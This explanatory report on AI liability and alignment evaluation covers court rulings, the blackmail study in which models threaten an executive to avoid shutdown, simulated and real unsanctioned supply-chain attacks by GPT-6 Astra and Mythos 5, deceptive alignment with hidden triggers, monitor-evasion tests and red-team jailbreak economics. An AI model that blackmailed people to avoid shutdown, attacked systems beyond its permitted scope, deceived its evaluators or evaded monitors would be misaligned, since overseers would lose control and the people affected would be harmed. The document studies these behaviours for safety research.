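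A few outputs may be enough for a claim to survive a motion to dismiss. In a related case in October 2025, Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin. In a suit by music publishers against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Outputs that lawyers produced for a lawsuit could support different conclusions from those that customers obtained in ordinary use.

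A German court has gone further and ruled on who is responsible for such outputs. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, in whole or in large part, in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible because their prompts had produced the lyrics.

The Munich Regional Court rejected this in *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. It reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data, had designed and operated the models, and was responsible for their memorizing the lyrics. In the court's view, the models had the decisive influence on what the outputs contained, since simple prompts were enough to produce them. The court left open the possibility of a different result if a user had supplied most of the content or worked hard to extract it.

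The court also held that a model that has memorized lyrics contains a copy of them, which infringes copyright even before anyone asks for the lyrics. The court treated the outputs as evidence of that copy. A long search for such outputs might therefore still help to prove memorization, even if it made the user partly responsible for them. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

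### A false accusation that its reader doubted

Mark Walters, a radio host in the US state of Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation over an answer ChatGPT gave to a journalist, Frederick Riehl. In 2023 Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. It correctly summarized passages that he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the document instead, it first responded that it couldn't open links. He tried again, and it produced a false summary in which Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, was accused of embezzling money.

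In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several independent reasons. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and OpenAI warned users about errors. Riehl soon established that the story was false and did not publish it. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no financial or other loss.

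The court found no evidence of negligence either. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about those that remained, and Walters had not identified anything a reasonable developer would have done differently. The court rejected the idea that releasing a chatbot that sometimes makes false statements is negligent in itself, because developers would then be liable for every false statement, however careful they had been.

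This is the clearest example of a court giving weight to a company's general efforts to improve its model. But those efforts were relevant because Walters had to prove fault. Careful development would not be a complete defense to a strict liability claim, and it did not stop the Munich court from finding infringement. The result in Walters's case might also have been different if Riehl had believed the answer and published it.

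### Effort, warnings, vulnerability and knowledge

None of these rulings sets a number of prompts beyond which an output becomes the user's responsibility. A court would learn more from why the user kept prompting than from how many prompts it took. Twenty attempts to defeat a filter suggest that the user knew the company didn't want to provide the answer, but if someone confided in a chatbot for 20 days, that may suggest only that they trusted it. The amount of effort still matters because it affects what a developer should have foreseen.

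In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe, and that they allege users can easily get around some safeguards. In a case about misleading claims, the court compares what the company told the public with what the product did. A user's success in getting around a safeguard could therefore support the states' case if the company had led people to expect the safeguard to hold.

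Warnings mattered in *Walters* because the claim depended on whether a reader would believe the statement. They matter less when they don't remove the danger. A teenager may know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still be influenced by one that seems to understand him. Terms of use are a particularly weak warning because people often accept them without reading them. OpenAI's reliance on its parental consent rule may also be awkward given its app's age rating, which the states say was 12+ or 13+.

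A user's vulnerability can help either side. The company can point to it as another possible cause of the harm, as OpenAI did with Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. But a company that knows some of its users are in crisis has more reason to design for them. US law generally holds a wrongdoer responsible for the full harm to an unusually vulnerable person, even if someone else would have suffered less. The plaintiff must still prove that the wrongdoing caused some of that harm.

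The developer's knowledge may be the most important factor in the cases about violence and suicide. Plaintiffs have support for a claim about the design if the developer knew in general that safeguards weaken, and for a claim that it should have intervened if a particular person's account was flagged. Using flags as evidence could give developers a reason to monitor less, because less monitoring produces fewer flags. Courts can reduce that incentive by asking whether the developer saw the danger or would have seen it with reasonable monitoring.

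## Whether an induced output shows that a model is misaligned

A court can hold a developer responsible for a harmful output without deciding whether the model is misaligned, meaning disposed to use its abilities against human intentions and values. People disagree about whether an output shows misalignment if it took effort to induce. Some count such an output as a failure of alignment, while others think it mainly reflects what the person did to get it.

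### The arguments from coverage and from character

The case for counting induced outputs is an argument from coverage:

1. A model is aligned only if it behaves acceptably in every situation it may meet.
2. Some of those situations are rare, and other people choose some of them.
3. Good average behavior puts no limit on how badly the model behaves in such situations.

A harmful output therefore counts against a model's alignment, no matter how someone obtained it.

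"Every situation" is too strong a standard if it means every possible input, because no model that samples its answers could pass. A more sensible standard covers the situations that could realistically arise in the model's job. Someone then has to list those situations, and the list is much longer for an agent with access to a company's servers than for a chatbot that answers questions about train times.

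When an attacker chooses the situation, the failure may be a security failure. If a stranger tricks a model into explaining how to make a poison, the model has followed the wrong person's wishes, but it may have no harmful aim of its own. A defender of the argument can reply that the developer wanted the model to refuse, and that the poison is just as dangerous either way. Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means, but the difference matters in practice because a filter may stop the stranger, while a model that pursues harmful aims unprompted needs retraining.

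A low average failure rate limits how often a model can fail in a common situation, but the model could still fail every time in a sufficiently rare one, just as it could for a small group of users.

The case against counting induced outputs is an argument from character:

1. An agent's character shows in what it does when nobody pushes it.
2. Enough pressure can make anyone behave badly.
3. Bad behavior under pressure therefore reveals the pressure and not the character.

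On this view, an induced output is no evidence of misalignment.

Some traits show only under pressure or temptation. A cashier who never steals while the manager is watching may be honest or merely careful. It is also hard to say what a language model does without being pushed. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that current models produce no behavior until someone gives them an input. The nearest equivalent to unpushed behavior is probably a model's response to an input that neither asks for bad behavior nor hints at it.

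Anyone can be pushed, but some people need much more pushing than others. One official takes a $50 bribe, and another gives way only when someone threatens her children. The amount of pressure it takes is therefore evidence of a person's character.

### An actor, a confession and an entrapped buyer

An output is evidence of misalignment to the extent that a misaligned model would be more likely to produce it than an aligned one. By Bayes' rule,

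odds after = odds before × P(output | misaligned) / P(output | aligned)

Suppose that before a test there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned. If a misaligned model would produce a certain output 30% of the time and an aligned one 1% of the time, seeing that output raises the chance to 23%. If the figures are 99% and 98%, the chance stays at about 1%.

An actor reciting a murderer's threats is like the second case, because a gentle actor says the lines as readily as a violent one. Summerfield and colleagues make the same comparison, and argue that we learn nothing about how a performer behaves elsewhere from watching them have rivals kneecapped on stage. But this defense doesn't cover acts that can cause real harm. An actor who fires a real gun without checking whether it is loaded has been reckless, even if the script called for a shot.

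A coerced confession is weak evidence for the same reason. If two days of threats would make 90% of guilty suspects and 60% of innocent ones confess, a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5. But if the suspect also reveals where the stolen money is, the threats don't explain how the suspect knew. Likewise, an accurate set of dangerous instructions shows that a model has the knowledge, even if it shows little about what the model tends to do. US courts exclude coerced confessions even when they are true, partly to discourage coercion, but an evaluator has no such reason to ignore a true result.

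The closest legal comparison is entrapment, a defense for people whom government agents induced to commit a crime. In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, legally bought two magazines with photographs of naked boys. Congress then made such purchases a crime, and government agents found his name on a mailing list. For 26 months they wrote to him posing as five invented organizations and a pen pal, sometimes describing such purchases as a stand against censorship. He finally ordered a magazine from them and was convicted.

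In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court reversed Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four. It held that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused was disposed to commit the crime before agents first approached him. Jacobson's earlier purchases didn't prove this, because they had been legal. The dissenting justices replied that agents had offered him only two chances to buy illegal material and he had taken both.

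This rule supports part of the argument from character, but the Court added that someone who promptly accepts a simple offer shows a disposition by accepting it. A model that gives a harmful answer to the first plain request resembles that person, while one that gives way after hundreds of carefully designed prompts is more like Jacobson, who gave way after 26 months of letters. Evaluators can also restart a model and see what it does without the earlier prompts, which a court cannot do with a defendant.

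Some states, including California, instead ask whether the police conduct would probably have led a normally law-abiding person to commit the crime. The equivalent test for a model is to put other models under the same pressure and compare the results.

The comparison with entrapment is limited because entrapment law determines whether the state may punish someone, whereas a developer wants to predict harm. A bank wouldn't have to hire a defendant as a guard just because his entrapment defense succeeded. The defense also doesn't apply when a private individual persuaded the defendant, and most people who will try to induce bad outputs from a released model are private individuals.

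### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models under heavy pressure but without asking them to do wrong. The researchers gave 16 leading models, from several developers, the job of handling email at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, they told the model to promote American industrial competitiveness and let it send emails. The emails it read showed that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon because the company's goals had changed, and that he was having an affair.

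Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers adapted it for them. In the adapted version, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

Much of the blame for results like these would fall on the scenario under the California test, because models from five developers mostly behaved the same way. The results are still a bad sign for anyone who planned to give those models a similar job. Human assistants who learned the same facts would be under pressure too, but most wouldn't resort to blackmail.

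The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that tests may understate how often a model would misbehave. But this comparison groups runs by the model's own conclusion, so whatever made some runs seem real may also have made blackmail more likely.

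### The charge that such scenarios are contrived

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, compare research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The early reports were exciting, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers studying scheming by AI models repeat several of the old mistakes, including relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions and describing their subjects as if they had human intentions.

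They object that the blackmail study closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, as Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. They also suspect that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Nobody would be alarmed if researchers told a model to recommend one dessert, also told it that another was better, and found that it wavered between the two. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing, but researchers would have to run an experiment with both stories to find out.

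The complaint about controls is weaker against the blackmail study than against some others. Anthropic ran a version with no threat of shutdown and no conflict over goals, and no model attempted blackmail. The models therefore weren't sending threats at random. But a model playing a role would also respond to motive, so this control doesn't rule out role-play.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes a larger and more systematic experiment, with more than 600,000 runs of 23 models in 11 simulated environments. The researchers switched 12 factors on and off independently. Six factors, such as a threat to the model's continued operation, were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. The other six, such as the date or an instruction to consult humans, should not change its incentives.

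Strategic factors explained about half of the changes in behavior. Giving the model a goal of its own, or implying that the humans had different aims, each raised the rate of unsanctioned behavior by a factor of about 1.5. AISI concludes that earlier findings partly reflect genuine misalignment in those situations, but acknowledges that choosing different factors could have changed how much the strategic ones explained. It also can't say why a conflict over goals has this effect. The conflict might give the model a motive or just draw attention to the harmful option. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post about the same research, distinguishes this way of testing theories of misalignment from the red team's work, which aims to find failures.

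Some researchers defend anecdotes by arguing that one example is enough to reveal a worst case. Summerfield and colleagues reply that if a tennis player calls an opponent's good serve out, one bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would suggest cheating. Blackmail in 96 out of 100 runs is a pattern, but all of those runs used the same story.

They also argue that a model that does harm only when instructed is less worrying than one that forms harmful goals, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is a good argument if the model reliably obeys instructions not to do something, but later tests at AISI found several models that did not reliably obey them.

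### GPT-6 Astra in simulated security tests

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) looked for supply-chain attacks in 100 simulated scenarios. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the target uses, so it can also harm everyone else who uses that software. In each scenario, the model had a difficult cybersecurity challenge and a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts at the challenge had failed, and somebody seemed to have left an internet connection on by accident. The instructions did not suggest attacking anyone outside the list.

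Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people that the tested model dealt with, so no real system was at risk. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had finished preparing an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

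For ten scenarios that had often led to attacks in early testing, the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. The number of runs with an attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49 (8%). Most of the attacks therefore seem to have depended on the original instructions being vague. The attacks in the four remaining runs are harder to excuse, because the model had a clear rule and broke it.

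Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs of these ten scenarios, while the two older models never did. The reply was always an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. A person could have said no, so the results apply best to agents that work unattended. But many agents do work this way, and the automatic reply AISI used is standard for such work.

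The rate depends on how evaluators build the simulation. Such attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%) in an earlier round, which OpenAI describes in its system card for Astra. Souly and colleagues made their simulations more realistic after early testing, but they still think Astra's awareness of being in a simulation may have caused some of the attacks.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol on replayed coding tasks. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier way to get the answer, which was to attack a forbidden system. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Both rankings can be right, because the tests involved different temptations. OpenAI's statement that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol is therefore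 incomplete unless it specifies the situations.

### An attack that nobody tried to induce

AISI built its simulations after a real incident in July 2026, when models it was testing for hacking ability went beyond their assigned targets. AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its incident report, which Willison quotes. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) links to reports of similar incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

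Nobody had pushed Mythos 5 toward this attack, so we can't use the argument from character to dismiss it as an induced output. The actor's defense looks more promising, because the model had described its victims as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that defense in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

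After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in circumstances where the models said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. This is direct evidence for Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that a model's answers to questions may not match its actions as an agent.

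Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning by Mythos 5, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. A model that was merely confused should sometimes make mistakes that support the opposite conclusion. The researchers call the pattern motivated reasoning, and they advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model mentions that it may be in a simulation.

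Their follow-up runs were also simulations, so a model may have continued because it noticed something artificial. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study for that reason. But the original attack was on a real person, and role-play can't excuse a model that continues after being told the harm is real.

### Opportunities that testers cannot fake

Mythos 5 treated a real situation as a test. A more dangerous model might correctly tell tests from real situations and behave well until it had a real opportunity to do harm. Researchers call a model deceptively aligned if it has aims of its own and behaves well so that nobody will correct it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra's good results can't rule this out.

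This possibility is specific to alignment. A weak lock is just as weak during an inspection, but a deceptively aligned model might behave badly only after it sees evidence that nobody is watching, or that an attack would succeed. Ordinary users may never supply that evidence, and a red team may be unable to fabricate it.

Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, describes an extreme example from the researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with two prime factors, which nobody is publicly known to have found. A computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them. A model could therefore behave well until it saw the correct factors, and then do something harmful. Testers couldn't trigger the behavior because they couldn't produce the factors. The model would fail the standard that covers all possible inputs even though it passed every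 test.

The example shows that a model can recognize some conditions more easily than people can imitate them, though no one expects that exact trigger. A cautious model could treat every situation as a test unless it saw overwhelming evidence that it wasn't. This caution would limit the danger because the model would pass up many real opportunities to cause harm, but acting on a single well-chosen one could be enough for a catastrophe.

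Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive if a deceptive model would pass almost as often as an aligned one. Likewise, an actor's threats are weak evidence of violence because violent and peaceful actors both say the lines in the script. If an aligned model passes 100% of tests and a deceptive one passes 99.9%, each pass multiplies the odds of deception by 0.999, which barely lowers them. Repeating the tests helps little if the deceptive model passes them all for the same reason.

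### When an evaluation can be trusted

Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argues that each method of testing a model's abilities or alignment depends on an assumption about the model.

| Method | Assumption it needs | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model test inputs without further training | The model isn't gaming the test | Ability or alignment |
| Train the model on the task by rewarding success, then test it | The model doesn't avoid the actions that training would reward | Mainly ability |
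| Train the model on examples like those in the test, then test it | The model can't manipulate its own training | Ability |
| Examine how well people understand the model's internal workings | Not yet clear | Potentially alignment |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can answer questions about biological weapons. If the model deliberately answers badly, training it on similar questions should stop it from doing so. Hubinger thinks a model would need detailed knowledge of its own training to resist, so this method should remain reliable until models are well beyond human ability. Training by reward is less reliable because it can't reinforce an action the model never tries.

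Neither kind of training shows what the model would have done by default, because the evaluator has just taught it the behavior. The methods that Hubinger trusts most for advanced models therefore measure ability, while the usual way of measuring alignment is the easiest to game. Hubinger proposes examining how a model works inside, but acknowledges that nobody knew how to measure such understanding reliably.

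These conclusions depend on how likely deceptive alignment is. Hubinger considers it quite likely and grants that others do not. Developers can look for deception earlier in training, since a model would probably make some revealing mistakes before it became good at deceiving. Finding no deception throughout training is better evidence than finding none in a single test at the end, though a model might learn to deceive quickly or leave few traces.

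A test can lose its value even if the model doesn't deceive anyone. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the released model is certain to pass that test but may still fail on similar cases that nobody tried. Tests that play no part in training avoid some of this problem. After it finished training Astra, OpenAI built one such test to see how models react when a warning or an access restriction blocks their work. Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is fair evidence of improvement at low stakes, but an agent that behaves well when it can't open a file may behave differently when it could disable its own monitoring.

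### Bad contexts and models that can play any part

Evaluators could search for the trigger instead of waiting for it. Some alignment researchers describe this task as finding "bad contexts". They start from a context in which the model behaves well and look for a related one in which it would insert a security flaw or lie. Running the model can confirm that a context is bad, but finding one is very hard. The researchers have suggested looking inside the model for patterns linked to bad behavior, then working backward to inputs that activate them. No such method worked when they set out the problem in early 2025.

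A successful search would also have to exclude jailbreaks. Almost any model will misbehave in some context, so finding such a context proves little about the model's disposition. One suggested test is what follows the input, since a single bad phrase is less serious than a long course of harmful actions in which each step leads to the next. Another is to count only inputs that nobody designed to mislead the model. Neither test is enough alone, because a strong jailbreak can also start a long course of harmful actions, and a criminal may deliberately create a real opportunity for a model that is disposed to take it.

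The problem gets harder as models become more capable. A model that can predict what a misaligned system would do is useful to safety researchers and novelists, but it can also act like such a system when asked. On a pessimistic view, a developer that builds a sufficiently capable model has therefore already built a dangerous one, because a skilled user can prompt it to behave that way. If the model has access to real tools, the fact that it is playing a part does not reduce the harm its actions cause.

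It matters a great deal whether a user or the model itself initiates a villainous role, which the pessimistic view overlooks. If a model acts like a villain only when a user sets up the role, the developer can still use it to monitor other systems or do safety research, and can concentrate on stopping the users who evoke the role. If the model takes up the role by itself during ordinary work, the developer can't rely on it even for those jobs. Mythos 5's attack is closer to the second case, because AISI had asked it only to solve a security challenge.

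## Safety cases built on measured effort

When the danger comes from users rather than the model itself, a developer can try to estimate how many of those users would succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could convert the time a red team spends getting past safeguards into expected harm per year, then compare that figure with a limit set in advance. AISI worked on the method with researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one way, but not the only way, to use test results in release decisions.

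The estimate draws on three of the four standards, leaving out the one based on the typical user's experience. It adds up expected harm over everyone who might try, as the standard for rare behavior at scale does. Each person's chance of success depends on the effort an attack takes. The developer also works out what would happen if somebody found a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

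The developer starts with one route to harm, such as making a particular kind of biological weapon, and with tests showing that the model could help if it had no safeguards. If the model couldn't help even without them, the developer could make a simpler argument, called an inability safety case, without having to show that the safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

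Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. The requests should cover each stage of the project in the same proportions as a real attacker's would. The people who build the safeguards must not see the list, because they could tune the safeguards to it.

Red teamers then try to get the answers. They may send any input, take the requests in any order, and use whatever a novice could use, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each red teamer's results form a curve relating the number of requests fulfilled to the time spent evading safeguards.

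A curve of total time spent against number of requests holds more information than a single time. One red teamer might search for 20 hours, find a universal jailbreak and then need a minute per request, while another might need two hours for every request. After ten requests, both would have spent about 20 hours. After 50, the first would have spent about 21 hours and the second 100.

Account bans need a separate test, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one to their total. A second red team measures how long that takes despite the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a red teamer worked for four hours and would have lost two accounts,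 and a new account takes six hours to get, their total is 16 hours.

The hypothetical developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every request on the list fulfilled in an afternoon, before any patch, whereas a real novice would need time to act on each answer before asking for the next. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. They assume experts have judged that a novice could use at most three answers a day.

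The developer combines the adjusted curves and extends them to cover longer attempts. It also needs to know how long attackers persist, because a safeguard that costs 100 hours stops someone who gives up after a weekend but may only delay someone who would work for a year. Experts estimate this, along with the number of attempts a year (a) and the average damage from a success (D). If f(t) is the share of attackers who persist for time t, and p(t) is their chance of success, the expected damage per year is

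R = a × D × Σ f(t) × p(t)

The uplift is the difference between two such figures:

U = R(model with safeguards) − R(no model)

The red team's results enter through p(t). Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) the number of days it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then

p(with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days) = p(unprotected, after r/Q days)

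For example, a novice who makes three requests a day needs 40 days to make 120 requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 50 days, the novice is as likely to succeed after 90 days with the protected model as after 40 days with the unprotected one.

This equation assumes that novices keep making the same requests however long the safeguards delay them. It can therefore make a well-protected model seem less useful to an attacker than no model. A sensible attacker would go back to other sources, so a developer should count negative uplift as zero. Otherwise the negative values could cancel out real uplift to more persistent attackers.

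### An invented case

The following numbers are invented. Each year 100 people try to cause a certain kind of harm, and the table shows how long they persist and how likely each is to succeed.

| Time before giving up | People | No model | Unprotected model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Three months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| One year | 10 | 1% | 5% | 3% |
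| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.13** | **0.86** | **0.36** |

The last figure, for example, is 60 × 0 + 30 × 0.002 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.36. The unprotected model would add 0.86 − 0.13 = 0.73 expected successes a year. With safeguards, it would add 0.36 − 0.13 = 0.23, so the safeguards remove about two thirds of the uplift.

Whether that is good enough depends on the damage. If a success does $100 million of damage on average, the model with safeguards adds $23 million a year, which is under a limit of $30 million. If a success does $10 billion on average, the model adds $2.3 billion a year. One extra success every four years or so might be tolerable for some kinds of fraud, but hardly for pandemics.

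The ten most persistent people account for 0.20 of the remaining 0.23. If five of the people who give up after a month kept going for a year, the uplift would rise to 0.33, or $33 million, and the model would fail. An average over all 100 people would therefore be little help. The developer would have to learn about the few who are unusually determined, and they are probably the hardest to study.

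A universal jailbreak that everyone could use would gradually bring the uplift back to 0.73. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a collapse with example figures. Attackers partway through an attempt kept their progress and then advanced as fast as if the model were unprotected. Because attempts took so long, risk did not rise above the limit until three months after the jailbreak appeared. The hypothetical developer promises to fix any such problem within a month by improving its safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access to the model.

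Suppose the expected damage in the invented case rose steadily from $23 million to $73 million a year over the 12 months after the jailbreak spread. It would pass $30 million after about seven weeks, so a fix within a month would be soon enough, but three months would be too long.

### Where the estimate could be too low

Real attackers might be better than the red team at defeating safeguards. Clymer and colleagues try to prevent this by having the developer hire people with a record of doing this, pay them well for success, and make sure they own no shares in the company. Red teamers also learn the score of each answer and can try again five minutes later, whereas a novice could lose weeks by acting on a wrong answer.

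These precautions are sensible, but the safety case compares the average red teamer with the average novice, and a jailbreak can spread after just one person finds it. If 20 red teamers each have a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, the chance that at least one of them finds one is 18%. If 10,000 hobbyists each have a 0.1% chance, at least one of them almost certainly will. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and to monitor the internet for jailbreaks that other people discover. The published prices of jailbreaks could serve as a rough check on the red team's curves.

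If the safeguards had no effect on the ten most persistent attackers in the invented case, and everyone else did as badly as before, the uplift would be 0.43, enough to put the model over its limit.

The restriction to novices leaves out people who may be more dangerous. Suppose two trained specialists also make an attempt each year, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 10% to 30% despite its safeguards. They would add 0.4 expected successes, more than all 100 novices together. The safety case covers such people with a separate claim that the model can't add much risk except by helping novices along the chosen route. That claim is hard to defend for specialists, who may need only a few answers and can tell which ones are right. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.

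Nobody has a list of would-be attackers, so the figure of 100 would have to come from expert judgment. The uplift is proportional to the number of attackers, and 131 would push the invented case over $30 million. The method also assumes that this number stays the same whether or not the model exists. If news of a helpful model drew in 50 more people with the same mix of persistence, there would be 0.54 expected successes a year with the model and still 0.13 without it, an uplift of 0.41. A widely reported jailbreak could also draw in more people, but the simulation assumes that it wouldn't.

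The promise to fix problems within a month is useful only if the developer notices them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, and that its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons worsened as a result. Eleven months is far longer than the three-month delay in the simulation. In the invented case, if the safeguards collapsed completely for eleven months, the expected damage would rise to an annual rate of about $69 million before the fix began.

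The month is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues say. It would be far too long for harms that someone could cause within days of getting a jailbreak, and they leave such cases to future work. They also assume that the developer runs the model on its own servers and can restrict access to it.

A developer can allow for all this by choosing pessimistic figures, but their effects multiply. Doubling the number of attackers, their chance of gaining from the model and the damage from each success would make the estimate eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and recommend caution when a conclusion depends on its details. The uplift model may be most useful for showing which inputs matter. In the invented case, a developer would learn more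 from studying how long attackers persist than from measuring how the safeguards affect people who give up after a month.

A developer could also use the same formula to check whether other kinds of protection would reduce risk more than adding another safeguard, such as a filter. Better vaccines would reduce D, and tighter control of laboratory supplies would reduce everyone's chance of success, whether or not they used the model.

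### Misalignment has no population of attackers

The red team's results in Clymer and colleagues' safety case are valid only if the model behaves in the test as it will after release. Clymer and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a model is unlikely to have hidden aims that would lead it to help novices build weapons, and that the models of early 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. The assumption is a minor part of a safety case about misuse, but a case about misalignment would depend mostly on it.

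The other inputs have no obvious equivalent for a model with harmful aims. Experts can use police records, surveys and banned accounts to estimate how many people attempt a crime each year, but they have no such records of how often a model would act on its aims or how long it would wait before doing so.

The attempts would not be independent either. Clymer and colleagues treat each attacker's success as unrelated to the others'. Copies of one model share the same parameters, so if one copy is disposed to sabotage its developer, the rest probably are too. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being disposed to sabotage, and would then commit 100 acts of it in a year. The expected number is one a year, the same as for a large group of unrelated attackers who average one success a year. But there is a 99% chance that the developer would see no sabotage, and it would have no small failures to learn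 from before the serious ones.

Some of the method does carry over. Evaluators can measure how hard it would be for a model to get a harmful act past its developer's defenses, whether or not it would try. The nonprofit METR (2026) has a prototype of such a test, which measures how well monitors catch agents doing side tasks and how well agents evade the monitors. The agent takes the red team's place, so the test underestimates the agent's ability to evade monitors if the agent doesn't try its best. The premise that the red team is at least as able as the attacker then depends on the same doubtful assumption about the model's motives.

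### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a structured argument about misalignment. It covers Mythos 5 and other models, and it rests on eight claims. Among them are that:

- models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can keep hidden
- the expected harm from known misalignment is low
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely
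- if such misalignment does exist, Anthropic's protections are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe

Like the misuse case, this one multiplies the chance of a threat by the chance that the defenses fail. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience of earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, and an alignment assessment of the finished models.

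The reassurance a pass gives depends on the assessment's sensitivity, the share of misaligned models it would catch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of unnoticed misalignment is 4% before the assessment, and that an aligned model always passes. If the assessment would catch 95% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If it would catch only half, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. If the protections would then fail 40% of the time, the overall risk is 0.08% in the first case and 0.8% in the second. In the misuse case, the developer can narrow down a doubtful figure by paying more red teamers, but nobody can assemble a representative sample of misaligned models to test an assessment on. Deliberately training some helps, but they may be easier to catch than a model that became misaligned by accident.

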